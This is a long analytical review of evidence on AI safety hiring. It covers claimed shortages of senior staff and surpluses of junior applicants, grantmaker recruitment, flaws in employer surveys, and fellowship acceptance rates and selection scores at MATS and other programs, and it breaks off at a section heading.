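| Senior Program Officer | 5 or more years | 2 or more years in AI safety, plus 6 or more elsewhere |

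Coefficient Giving counts as experience any period in which a person spent a significant fraction of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety, including a research master's degree on alignment or time in a mentorship program. Somebody a year out of university could therefore become a "Senior" Program Associate, the lowest grade in the hiring round. A count based on job titles would wrongly classify that junior post as senior.

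Coefficient Giving is equally flexible about chiefs of staff, a role that 80,000 Hours groups with senior management. In the 2026 round, it invited candidates "from early-career to very senior" to apply for chief of staff of the AI governance team, and planned to shape the job around whoever it hired. For another post supporting a senior leader, it said only that candidates would "ideally" have done chief-of-staff or generalist work before.

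Staff have disagreed about how much experience grantmakers need. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 after two and a half years as a grantmaker there, said in an online discussion that the organization had little trouble getting bright young people to apply. He thought it was harder to find people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others, set strategy and build teams.

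Muehlhauser partly disagreed. He said that the more senior jobs and some specialist ones, such as those on information security and China, require several years of work experience, but that generalist grantmaking often suits people straight out of university. He named four colleagues, including Hazell and Catherine Brewer, whom his team had hired as they finished their undergraduate degrees or around graduate school. All four had directed large sums and contributed to the team's strategy within their first 18 months.

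These graduates already had relevant experience. Brewer had helped run programming for a student group at Oxford and completed two fellowships before applying, according to Bergal. Max Nadeau, who joined the technical side, had taught at a machine learning bootcamp and interned at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. A reader of the discussion pointed out that the four people Muehlhauser named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also gave no examples of graduates who had struggled. The cases show that some well-prepared graduates can do the job, but not what proportion can.

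Muehlhauser added that his organization can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. MATS described the same bottleneck among researchers, and Muehlhauser's organization faces it despite being among the best-funded in the field. Hazell explained that supervision is particularly demanding in grantmaking because a busy manager has more trouble quickly checking a new grantmaker's judgment than a new researcher's work, which can be reviewed before anyone outside the organization sees it. A grantmaker's mistake may also send a large sum to the wrong project. Funders therefore hire cautiously and take longer to let new people work on their own.

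Experience matters here mainly because beginners need managers. But a lack of suitable juniors may also limit hiring. 80,000 Hours says that even entry-level grantmaking jobs are hard to get, because funders have high standards for whom they trust with millions of dollars. If managers are the main constraint, graduate hiring should rise soon after Coefficient Giving recruits experienced staff, whereas more managers would make little difference if the main constraint is its standards for juniors. Yearly figures on the number of graduates hired and experienced managers available would help to separate the two explanations.

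80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving provides most of its funding and used to employ the guide's author, and that the guide draws on interviews with Coefficient Giving staff. The guide's account of the shortage is therefore largely the funder's own view, although the guide says other major funders have also reported having too few staff.

The reader who had asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire more young people also objected that it may be making the work harder than necessary. The reader pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which temporarily recruits people who know the community well but may lack six years of experience in AI safety. These recruits investigate for a month or two and distribute millions of dollars. If that works, the reader argued, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same.

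Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, the fund's recruits almost entirely judge incoming applications. He said his own team would probably use most of its new capacity to work out which projects are missing and find people to found them, which takes far more time and context. His answer implies that the shortage depends partly on a funder's strategy. A funder that only chose among incoming proposals could use less experienced people, though it might miss projects that nobody had thought to propose.

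### Recurring roles and the experience they require

The 2025 survey, the career review and Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring round all include chiefs of staff. The review and Kidd both name senior operations leaders and research managers, and mid-sized organizations in the 2024 MATS study also put managers first. Policy experience comes up in the survey, BlueDot's interviews and the 2026 round, in which Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in people who had worked in government or at a think tank. It also sought a China specialist fluent in Mandarin, so three of the four profiles in the 2025 survey match job openings at one employer. Among these sources, only the survey mentions European citizens. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* similarly found that leadership advertisements most often combine management with operations, strategy or policy skills.

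The sources disagree more about years of experience. For jobs outside technical research, some leaders in the 2025 survey thought one to three years could be enough. Kidd wanted executives who had managed and grown teams of 30 or more, which few people do in three years. BlueDot's hiring managers would accept a few impressive projects in place of a long career. Several participants in the 2026 generalist interviews thought senior roles required professional judgment that takes years or even decades to develop.

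Part of the disagreement comes from grouping different jobs together. Someone with two years of experience might run a fellowship's application process very well but would probably struggle to build the finance and hiring systems for an organization that is doubling in size. The disagreement about chiefs of staff is harder to explain this way, because that title itself covers such different jobs.

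Employers also disagree about whether management or an understanding of AI safety is harder to learn. The expert who would give up years of management experience for good strategic judgment assumes that a young insider can learn to manage. Several participants in the generalist interviews instead assumed that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One participant thought that a strong project manager without research knowledge would struggle as a research manager, while another thought such a person would soon catch up. The best evidence that senior professionals can learn quickly was one senior hire with no AI safety background who picked up the necessary context within weeks and became very effective.

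Employers who require AI safety context will see a shortage wherever experienced candidates lack it, while other employers may find the same candidates suitable. Experienced outsiders seem to often meet employers who require that context. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years of professional experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made.

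## How much the employer surveys can show

Whether employers report a shortage also depends on who is asked and how the question is worded. The organizations that ran recent surveys of AI safety employers have published few details of their methods, so errors from either source are hard to check for.

Some older surveys are easier to examine. Between 2017 and 2019, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed leaders in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some worked at AI safety organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others at global health or animal welfare charities.

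### Who gets asked

Most respondents in 2017 and 2018 answered at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only event. In *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* (2019), the Centre for Effective Altruism said that a small team of its staff had chosen whom to invite that year. According to the Centre's summary, 33 of the 56 people who received the survey answered it. Someone from Rethink Charity, which had taken part in earlier years, commented that they weren't invited this time. Another reader estimated that about half the respondents worked in London, and objected that a list of people who shape a movement's direction is subjective and depends on the organizers' networks.

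MATS similarly relied on its own knowledge of the field. This could bias a survey about senior hiring in either direction. Well-connected directors may hear of more candidates and fill senior jobs more easily than others, but they may also run the organizations that are growing fastest and need the most managers.

Even a random sample of this size would give only rough numbers. Suppose that 60 percent of the 38 leaders who answered the 2025 survey by Barnes and Todd had named the same role. The 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 38), or about 16 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 44 to 76 percent. If the whole field had only 100 leaders, the margin would shrink to about 12 points.

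Rankings are even less certain. If 23 of the 38 respondents named chiefs of staff and 17 named policy experience, with 10 naming both, the gap would be 16 percentage points with a margin of error of about 23, so the order could easily be due to chance. The margin-of-error formulas also assume that every leader was equally likely to take part, which was not true of any of these surveys.

People who don't reply add to the uncertainty. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 37 people responded and 18 didn't. Twenty respondents said their organization would need more operations staff over the next five years. Even if all 37 answered that question, the share of everyone invited whose organization would need more operations staff could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the other 18 did, to 69 percent, if all of them did.

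### Repeated answers from the same people

Sixteen of the 17 organizations that 80,000 Hours listed as taking part in its 2017 survey appeared again in 2018, and it also emailed the 2017 participants to fill gaps. The results had changed little, and 80,000 Hours wrote that this made it more confident in the earlier survey. But the two surveys covered largely the same organizations, and probably many of the same people, so the similar answers mostly show that leaders hadn't changed their minds. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that reading the 2017 results might have influenced some of the 2018 answers on the value of hires.

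In 2019, "operations" received 16 fewer mentions than the year before, after the Centre for Effective Altruism adjusted for differences between the samples. The Centre suggested that the movement might have begun to close the gap, but warned that new respondents could explain some of the changes.

Overlap is harder to detect in the AI safety surveys because they are anonymous. The latest rounds by 80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot Impact could have reached as few as 38 people or more than 70, depending on how many took part in more than one. If a director described the same failed search in all three, one vacancy would have been reported three times.

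In late April 2026, a field-builder new to AI safety gathered all the posts and documents they could find from roughly the previous three years on the field's hiring needs. They warn in the resulting review that the evidence comes largely from a few people and organizations that publish a lot. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers supplied much of the material on grantmaking, and Kidd and MATS supplied much of the rest. Kidd and Hazell also gave feedback on the review, so it wasn't fully independent of the people who had produced the evidence.

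The reviewer found no systematic data on whether leaders are scarce, but guessed that they are because a few organizations had reportedly struggled for a long time to find one and senior staff were lacking in general. The case for a shortage of founders rested on anecdotes and on reasoning from vague information, and the reviewer knew of no incubator that had reported too few promising founders. Public information on hiring at governance organizations was also limited, and the most comprehensive account dated from 2023. The evidence for a senior shortage is therefore stronger for research supervisors, whom MATS asked about directly, than for executives and founders.

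### Hard to find, needed or vacant

In 2025, 80,000 Hours reported which profiles employers had the most trouble finding. An employer that easily hires nine engineers but spends a year looking for a chief of staff will name the chief of staff, even though most of its vacancies were for engineers. Employers are also unlikely to name a role they haven't tried to fill. The published list doesn't include research leads, perhaps because they were easy to find, or perhaps because few of the 38 organizations were looking for one.

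Respondents also answer differently about the whole field than about their own organization. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked about both and let respondents pick up to six kinds of talent for each. Only 7 people said their own organization would need more government and policy experts, but 23 said the movement as a whole would. For operations, the numbers were 20 and 21. Respondents may have thought that policy experts should work in government or at organizations that didn't exist yet. A job seeker who saw only the larger number could wrongly expect many more policy vacancies than these employers planned to create.

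None of the surveys counted open jobs by level. In 2018, leaders rated their organizations' talent constraints at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their funding constraints at 1.5. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) put the number of jobs across about 20 such organizations at only 20 to 40 a year, or one or two each. A severe talent constraint could therefore mean that an organization had one important job it couldn't fill.

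In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked leaders to describe other constraints in their own words. They most often mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train new people. One wrote that the organization could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision, and MATS described the same limit on hiring six years later. A score for "talent" alone wouldn't have shown whether the organization lacked candidates or supervisors.

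A reader of *AI safety is maturing*, an analysis of how generalists enter the field, argued that AI safety organizations cannot define their own needs, and so write poor job requirements and screen candidates badly. If that is right, better sampling would measure employers' views more precisely but would not correct their mistakes about what they need. The reader suggested asking people in mature fields how they had solved their hiring problems.

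### The money value of a hire

The older surveys also asked leaders to value their staff in money. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders stated how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for a further three years. The median was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. One extreme answer raised the average for senior hires from $3.6 million to $7.6 million.

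In 2018, 80,000 Hours changed the question to how much money leaders would need if the person had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. Employers answering the 2017 version could imagine having hired someone else, while those answering the new one had to imagine losing a colleague who already knew the job. The medians rose to $450,000 and $3 million, although the averages fell slightly. The samples of 23 to 27 people are too small to show whether the new wording, different respondents or a change in the market caused the rise. 80,000 Hours also blurred the two questions in its 2018 summary, which described the answers as the value of having the right person available three years earlier.

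Some readers wondered why organizations that valued staff so highly hired slowly and turned away people who seemed qualified. In May 2019, 80,000 Hours replied that mistakes had probably inflated the estimates, and advised readers not to base career decisions on them. Most respondents had apparently spent only a couple of minutes on the question. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not how they would adapt, what else they could do with the money, or how much of a manager's time the loss would free.

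80,000 Hours also gave reasons why an organization might honestly state a high figure and still not hire. An organization that raises money easily would give up a large donation to keep almost anyone useful. A current employee has also already been selected and trained. If replacing that employee takes a month of senior staff time, and the organization values that month at $100,000, the employee is worth $100,000 more than an equally good applicant.

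Supervision costs can make small differences between candidates matter a great deal. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After subtracting that cost, the best candidate adds $50,000, the next $10,000 and the last nothing. An employer could value the first very highly and reasonably reject the last, whose work is worth only a third less. This would also explain why organizations short of supervisors turn down competent juniors.

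Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* distinguished several of these ideas. The research organization surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders who mostly worked on building the effective altruism community. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some complained that the questions about hires were particularly hard to understand.

| Year | What the money would make up for | Average, junior | Average, senior |
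|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A recent hire not being available to anyone for three more years | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 2018 | A recent hire not working for anyone for the next three years | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | Hiring the second-choice candidate instead of the first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Leaving the job unfilled | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
| 2024 | A person with the potential of a typical hire not joining the community | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

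The 2024 answers came from the same small group at the same event, yet the average for a senior hire was 16 times as high under one wording as under another, and the average for a junior hire was 23 times as high. The wording affected the averages much more than any change in the job market between 2017 and 2018 could have.

The median value of a senior hire was four to five times that of a junior one under all three of the 2024 wordings. But a director can be worth more than an assistant even when there are plenty of good directors. One sign of scarcity is how much of a hire's value the employer would lose by taking the second choice. On average, the loss from taking the second choice was 33 percent of the loss from leaving the job unfilled for juniors, and 31 percent for seniors. By this rough measure, employers found their best senior candidates no harder to replace than their best junior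 ones, relative to what each was worth. The sample was small, few of the organizations specialized in AI safety, and the question didn't fit searches that ended without any suitable candidate. Still, the survey gives little evidence that the high values for senior hires reflect scarcity.

Loose language about talent also affected job seekers. *The career and the community* (2019) called the phrase "talent-constrained" very misleading, and described talented people, particularly recent graduates without experience, who couldn't find jobs in effective altruism and became disillusioned. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion. It recommended naming the specific skills a field lacks, and pointed out that the rarer the required combination of skills, the less likely any given applicant is to have it.

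### The surveyors' interests

80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot Impact all offer services that become more attractive when employers report a gap. 80,000 Hours ended its 2025 summary by directing readers to its job board and its list of career development opportunities. It also recruits for employers, and its headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in a single quarter, according to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (2026). Three of its staff responded to each of the surveys from 2017 to 2019.

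The 2024 money-value survey involved a more direct conflict of interest. Rethink Priorities carried it out with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, both of which bring people into the movement. From the answers, Rethink Priorities inferred that a project would seem to justify an annual budget of $2 million if it recruited one typical junior employee a year who would not otherwise have joined. Many of the people who gave the estimates ran or funded such projects.

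In its 2025 report, MATS Research thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for essential donations and asked readers for more. MATS didn't name the funders it interviewed about the people they wanted it to train, so readers cannot tell whether those funders were its own donors.

These organizations are also unusually well placed to know what employers lack. Headhunters hear what hiring managers ask for and see which candidates those managers contact, and MATS learns which of its fellows get jobs. An outside researcher with no stake in the answer would probably have trouble getting the same directors to talk. 80,000 Hours repeatedly warned readers against its own striking figures, which an organization trying to exaggerate the gap would probably not have done.

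MATS gains little by reporting a senior bottleneck, since it mostly trains people near the start of their research careers. A donor who believed the report might fund experienced managers instead of more fellowships. This makes the finding more credible than MATS's conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, which supports its own work. However, MATS could also use a senior shortage to justify longer programs or programs for experienced people. Its interests therefore give little reason to doubt that supervisors are scarce, but more reason to want independent evidence on whether more fellowships would help.

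### What a better survey would record

A better survey would ask employers about specific hiring searches instead of their general impressions. The surveyor would publish a list of AI safety organizations, approach all of them, and report how many of each kind refused. The field is small enough to make this feasible. One person with access to hiring records would answer for each organization. Repeating the survey with the same organizations would show changes over time that weren't due to a different set of respondents.

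For every search in the past year, including unadvertised ones, the employer would record:

- the title, the years of experience required and how much supervision the person would get
- the dates on which the search opened and closed
- the number of finalists the employer judged qualified
- the offers made and declined, with the candidates' reasons
- whether the employer hired someone from outside, promoted someone or gave up

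Together, these details would help distinguish between the reasons an employer might say "we can't find anyone". If a search for a research lead lasts eight months and produces no qualified finalists, either few candidates meet the employer's standard or the employer looked in the wrong places. If three qualified finalists decline offers, the pay, location or work may be the problem. If four qualified finalists are available and the employer makes no offer, the employer may be too selective or indecisive. A junior surplus would appear as many qualified finalists for each junior job.

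The survey would need both the number of searches and their length because a count of open jobs mixes the two. When hiring is steady, the average number of open jobs equals the number that open each year multiplied by the average time they stay open, in years. For example, about 6 senior jobs would be open at any time if 12 opened each year and took six months to fill, and so would about 6 junior jobs if 72 opened each year and took one month. A count on a single day would not show that the senior jobs take six times as long to fill.

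Employers would separately list the people they would hire if the right candidate appeared, and state whether they had the money and permission to hire them. To test employers' judgment, the surveyor could also follow rejected finalists for a year or two and see whether they did similar work well elsewhere. Some long interviews would still be useful, because numbers alone wouldn't show why a search failed. After the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours considered interviewing fewer leaders and discussing their answers until they reached a stable view.

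Some of the necessary records probably exist already. De Santis reports that roughly half the people who eventually got the jobs 80,000 Hours ran searches for had never been in its database of more than 16,000 candidates, so the organization must know the outcomes of many of those searches. Breaking the outcomes down by level and adding dates would show whether senior searches take longer or fail more often, at least among employers that use a headhunter.

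## Applications to junior research fellowships

Most of the numbers behind the claim that AI safety has too many junior candidates come from fellowships, many of which publish their acceptance rates. An acceptance rate measures only competition for places, so a program that rejects 95 percent of its applicants could be turning away hundreds of capable people or almost none.

### The MATS round of summer 2026

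The most detailed figures cover the summer 2026 round at MATS. They come from a set of 31 unsigned analyses, dated May 10, 2026, that MATS (2026) seems to have prepared while planning its autumn round. The set is on a separate website from the program's main one. It almost certainly comes from inside MATS, because the writer had anonymized data on applicants' scores, mentors' decisions and evaluations of past fellows, and mentions a colleague by first name. The technical notes refer to a "project memory" and to a type of instruction file that programmers write for Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that an AI system did much of the work.

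Public information is consistent with the figures. MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 percent of them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a review of rejection letters from about 20 organizations, lists a separate MATS letter for people who reached the third stage in summer 2026. But the analyses contain errors, some of them obvious from their own tables, so it seems unlikely that anyone checked them closely.

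Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more of five research tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and most of those who reached the third stage did so because of their scores. There they chose which mentors to apply to, and the mentors ranked the people they would accept. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

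| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a work test, interview or similar attention from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

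More than half of all applicants, 1,187 people, were rejected between the first screen and the mentors' review. Mentors considered hardly any of them, so their rejection shows little about what mentors would have thought of them.

The mentors' lists give a better idea of the surplus of acceptable applicants than the acceptance rate does. Of the 189 people on the lists, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list, so mentors found one acceptable applicant without a place for every two who got an offer. That surplus is far smaller than the total of 2,077 people without offers. It is also a minimum, because mentors could only rank people they knew about and probably had little reason to rank many more than they could take.

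MATS made offers to 6.4 percent of applicants who chose the empirical track, 5.4 percent in technical governance, 5.2 percent in theory, 3.8 percent in policy and strategy, and 2.2 percent in compute infrastructure. These groups overlap because applicants could choose several tracks. In the table, compute infrastructure applicants passed every stage at lower rates than empirical applicants, and theory applicants did better than empirical ones only at getting onto mentors' lists. This conflicts with the commentary beside the figures, according to which theory and compute infrastructure applicants passed most stages at higher rates than empirical ones.

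### Acceptance rates at other programs

Several other fellowships are about as selective. Pivotal, which has 129 alumni from seven cohorts, typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants and puts the range for similar programs at 1 to 5 percent. In a 2026 review of the field's talent constraints, Weronika Żurek put acceptance rates at many research fellowships below 3 percent, citing research that Żurek had not yet published. Żurek also estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs in 2026, a figure that Thomas-Walters repeats in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). A single MATS round of 126 people would make up only 5 or 6 percent of these graduates, so most attend other programs, some of which are much less selective.

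SPAR, an unpaid three-month online research program, is one of the less selective programs and doesn't require research experience. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. For fall 2025, it expected to accept over 200 people, and an applicant who blogs as yeedrag put the acceptance rate for that round at around 18 percent. If both figures are right, about 1,100 people applied.

Competition was already strong by 2023. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) describes a summer fellowship that received 631 applications and ended up with 31 places, an acceptance rate of 4.9 percent. Only 294 of the applications were for AI governance or technical AI safety, because ERA then also covered other global risks, in areas such as climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. In a more recent round, yeedrag received an offer from ERA and believed that only about 1 percent of applicants did,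 but gave no source.

These rates are hard to compare because programs can count applicants at different points. Kidd has said that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Among applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7 percent. In 2026, applicants who reached the mentors' review had almost a 16 percent chance of an offer, nearly three times the rate for all applicants.

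The effort an application requires also affects how many people apply. MATS (2026) shortened its form for the summer round so that most people could finish it in one to two hours, and completed applications rose to 2,210, from 1,296 in the previous round. Some of the increase may reflect growing interest in AI safety, but the shorter form probably also attracted people who wouldn't have spent a whole day on an application. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on its 2023 form, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey reported spending 6.8 hours on average.

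### How repeat applications inflate the surplus

Suppose that 4,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, which receive 20,000 applications for a total of 1,000 places. If every place goes to a different person, 25 percent of applicants get a place, although only 5 percent of applications succeed. The programs send 19,000 rejections, but only 3,000 people get no place. In general, the share of people who get a place equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the average number of applications per person.

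The number of graduates is therefore a poor guide to how many people applied. If 2,000 fellows graduate in a year and programs accept 5 percent of applications on average, the programs must have received 40,000 applications. These could have come from 40,000 people who each applied once, or from 4,000 people who each applied ten times. In the first case, there would be far more applicants than places and only 5 percent of people would get in, whereas in the second, half would.

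yeedrag's applications show how one person can appear many times in these statistics. yeedrag applied to seven programs and spent roughly 60 hours on forms, tests and interviews. SPAR, ERA and a fellowship called Astra made offers. MATS and another program said no, one application was still undecided, and yeedrag withdrew from the seventh after accepting Astra's offer. The result was two fellowships, since yeedrag took part in SPAR before accepting Astra. Each of the other programs would count an application that didn't lead to a place, even though the applicant had found one.

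People also apply several times within a program. ERA's 631 applications in 2023 came from 556 people, because some applied in more than one subject. In MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, some people in the last stage applied to one or two mentors or groups of mentors, and others to more than 20. SPAR recommends applying to lots of projects. In fall 2025, its most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five. If the popular project had four places, it would have accepted 1.6 percent of its applicants, and a mentor there could report having very many candidates while another mentor in the same program had very few.

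Others apply again in later rounds. About 26 percent of applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Almost all the rejection letters in the 2026 review advised people to reapply. Adding up several years of applications would therefore count many people two or three times.

Graduate totals also include repeat participants. One of the fellows introduced in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* had already completed two technical AI safety fellowships. The 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to graduate in 2026 probably include some who finished two programs that year and many who had finished one earlier. A count of new junior researchers would have to count the first group only once and exclude the second.

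Programs could match their records to find out how many distinct people apply. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is building a database for programs to share information about participants and job applicants who consent. If enough programs join, they could use it to calculate the average number of applications per person. Combined with published acceptance rates, that average would give a usable estimate of how many people go without a place.

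### Whether applicants are junior

All fellows are junior in that they are in training, but many applicants have substantial education or experience. Anthropic opened its 2026 fellowship to promising technical people regardless of previous experience, and MATS describes its successful applicants as ranging from undergraduates to industry professionals. The ERA fellow who had completed two fellowships also has a doctorate.

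MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education of people who completed applications in five rounds, the last of which was summer 2026:

| Round | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
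| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

In round 9, more than 360 applicants had a doctoral education, although that may include students who hadn't finished. The sudden fall in the doctoral share to 8 percent in round 10 is probably due to an error or missing data, because the shares for that round add up to only 75 percent. If everyone in the missing quarter had a doctoral education, the true share would be 33 percent.

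The commentary doesn't match the table either. It describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees and a modest decline in doctoral applicants, but in the table the bachelor's share falls from 44 to 35 percent and the doctoral share rises in every round until the incomplete one. The earlier rounds suggest that applicants were becoming more educated.

Education is only a rough guide to seniority. A new PhD graduate may have led a research project for years without supervising anyone, and a software engineer with a bachelor's degree and 15 years of experience would appear in the same category as someone who finished a bachelor's degree last month. The table also covers applicants, not the people MATS accepted. Still, a count of fellowship applications includes people whom another employer might consider experienced.

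Some programs turn people away for being too experienced. ERA judged several of its 2023 applicants over-qualified and concluded that it should have explained more clearly who the program was for. ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, has a rejection letter for over-qualified applicants that encourages them to apply as teachers. If experienced people use fellowships to gain context and contacts, some of the apparent surplus of junior candidates consists of people trying to reach the senior jobs that employers have trouble filling.

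The MATS scoring system may put experienced people from other fields at a disadvantage. For the empirical track, research skills made up 50 percent of the overall score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The program multiplied the research score by 1 for experience directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 for experience in an adjacent field and by 0.6 for experience in a distant one. An applicant who scored 3 out of 4 in all three categories would get 3.0 overall with directly relevant research experience but 2.4 with experience in a distant field, slightly below the 2.46 average among empirical applicants who reached the mentors. It is reasonable to consider relevance for a 12-week project, but a biologist who had run a laboratory for ten years could rank below a student who had spent a year on AI safety.

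### What the selection scores predict

If selection reliably identified who would do well, most rejected applicants would be less suitable than those accepted. The MATS analyses tested this by comparing application scores with mentors' choices and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

The analysis of mentors' choices used AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant from the mentors' lists has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who isn't on any list. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that everyone on a list scored higher than everyone else.

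MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the overall score among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. This figure is partly circular. The score decided which applications most mentors saw, so low scorers had little chance of getting onto a list however capable they were. Among the 791 empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68. The score was still useful at that stage, but it would have put the wrong person first in about one pair out of three. (The stage-by-stage count has only 638 empirical applicants reaching the mentors, probably because the two analyses defined the stage differently.)

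The commentary's claim that 60 to 70 percent of the top-scoring tenth got onto a mentor's list cannot be right. The top fifth contained 338 people, of whom about 97 were on a list. Even if all 97 had been in the top tenth, they would have made up only 57 percent of its roughly 169 people.

While 0.82 is probably too high, 0.68 may be too low because of range restriction, which occurs when a study includes only people who have already passed a selection. For example, a university that admits only students with excellent marks in mathematics may find that those marks hardly predict grades, because the admitted students' marks are too similar. The same marks might have separated strong from weak students very well among all the applicants. ERA found only some positive correlation between its interview scores and scores on the written application, and took this as a reason to keep the interviews.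 A commenter on ERA's retrospective pointed out that it had interviewed only the 80 people with the best applications, which would have weakened the correlation.

Range restriction also affects the best-known result in the MATS analyses, which concerns a timed coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the test predicted admission in three earlier rounds, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among admitted fellows, however, test scores had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 with mentors' later ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that fellows with higher test scores always received higher ratings, and 0 means no consistent relationship. The writer concluded that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

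These results are weaker evidence against the test than they appear. Suppose the correlation between test scores and research performance is 0.40 among all applicants, and fellows' scores are half as spread out as applicants' scores. The correlation among fellows would be about 0.21. With around 70 fellows in a round, the margin of error is about 0.24, so a study of that size could easily find no statistically significant correlation even if the test were quite useful.

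Fellows with low test scores may also have had other strengths that persuaded mentors to take them. yeedrag, who got full marks on the test, knew people who had entered MATS with 480 or 500 out of 600 and wrote that most people with full marks don't get in. If the low scorers were unusually good at research, they would receive high ratings, and the test would look useless or even harmful among fellows. Still, MATS could reasonably want the test to distinguish good fellows from weaker ones after all its other selection, and the findings show that it couldn't.

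The analyses also measured how well the whole application predicted mentors' ratings, using explained variance, the share of the variation in fellows' ratings that a formula based on their applications can account for. At 0 percent, the formula does no better than giving everyone the average rating, and at 100 percent it reproduces every rating exactly.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that test scores, education and other application features explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variance in mentors' evaluation scores in three rounds, but the commentary puts the figure below 25 percent in every round. The samples had only 57, 67 and 55 fellows, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37, 58 and 55 for what should be the same samples.

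The writer also tested each formula on the same fellows used to create it, which makes the formulas look better than they are when samples are small. Five random numbers per person would on average explain about 9 percent of the variance among 57 people, so the 8 percent in the first of these rounds, which seems to have used five features, could be pure chance. The later rounds used more features, so part of their 34 and 26 percent is probably chance too.

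The ratings themselves are a poor measure of performance. Mentors rated each fellow on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in these four ratings. It called this a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work in one respect tends to rate everything highly. Fellows who are strong in one of these qualities may also tend to be strong in the others. Ratings also depend on how generous the mentor is and how difficult the project is, which no application form could predict.

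MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the MATS score with a measure that doesn't rely on mentors' ratings. A group of mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of the 2026 applicants a five-hour research engineering test that MATS hadn't designed. Among the 87 people who completed it, the correlation between their test results and the MATS score was only +0.05, and the true correlation in this group could plausibly be anything from −0.17 to +0.26. These people had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here as well.

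Medicine also has trouble predicting applicants' performance. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, used data from five emergency medicine training programs and found that the factors used to select doctors didn't correlate with their performance as interns. The problem therefore isn't unique to AI safety or to programs that use language models to grade applications.

Thomas-Walters cites another small dataset, which the researcher LawrenceC collected from a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who eventually did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Selection of this kind can probably rule out many unsuitable applicants, but it is unreliable for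 choosing between people with similar scores.

### Evidence about the people programs reject

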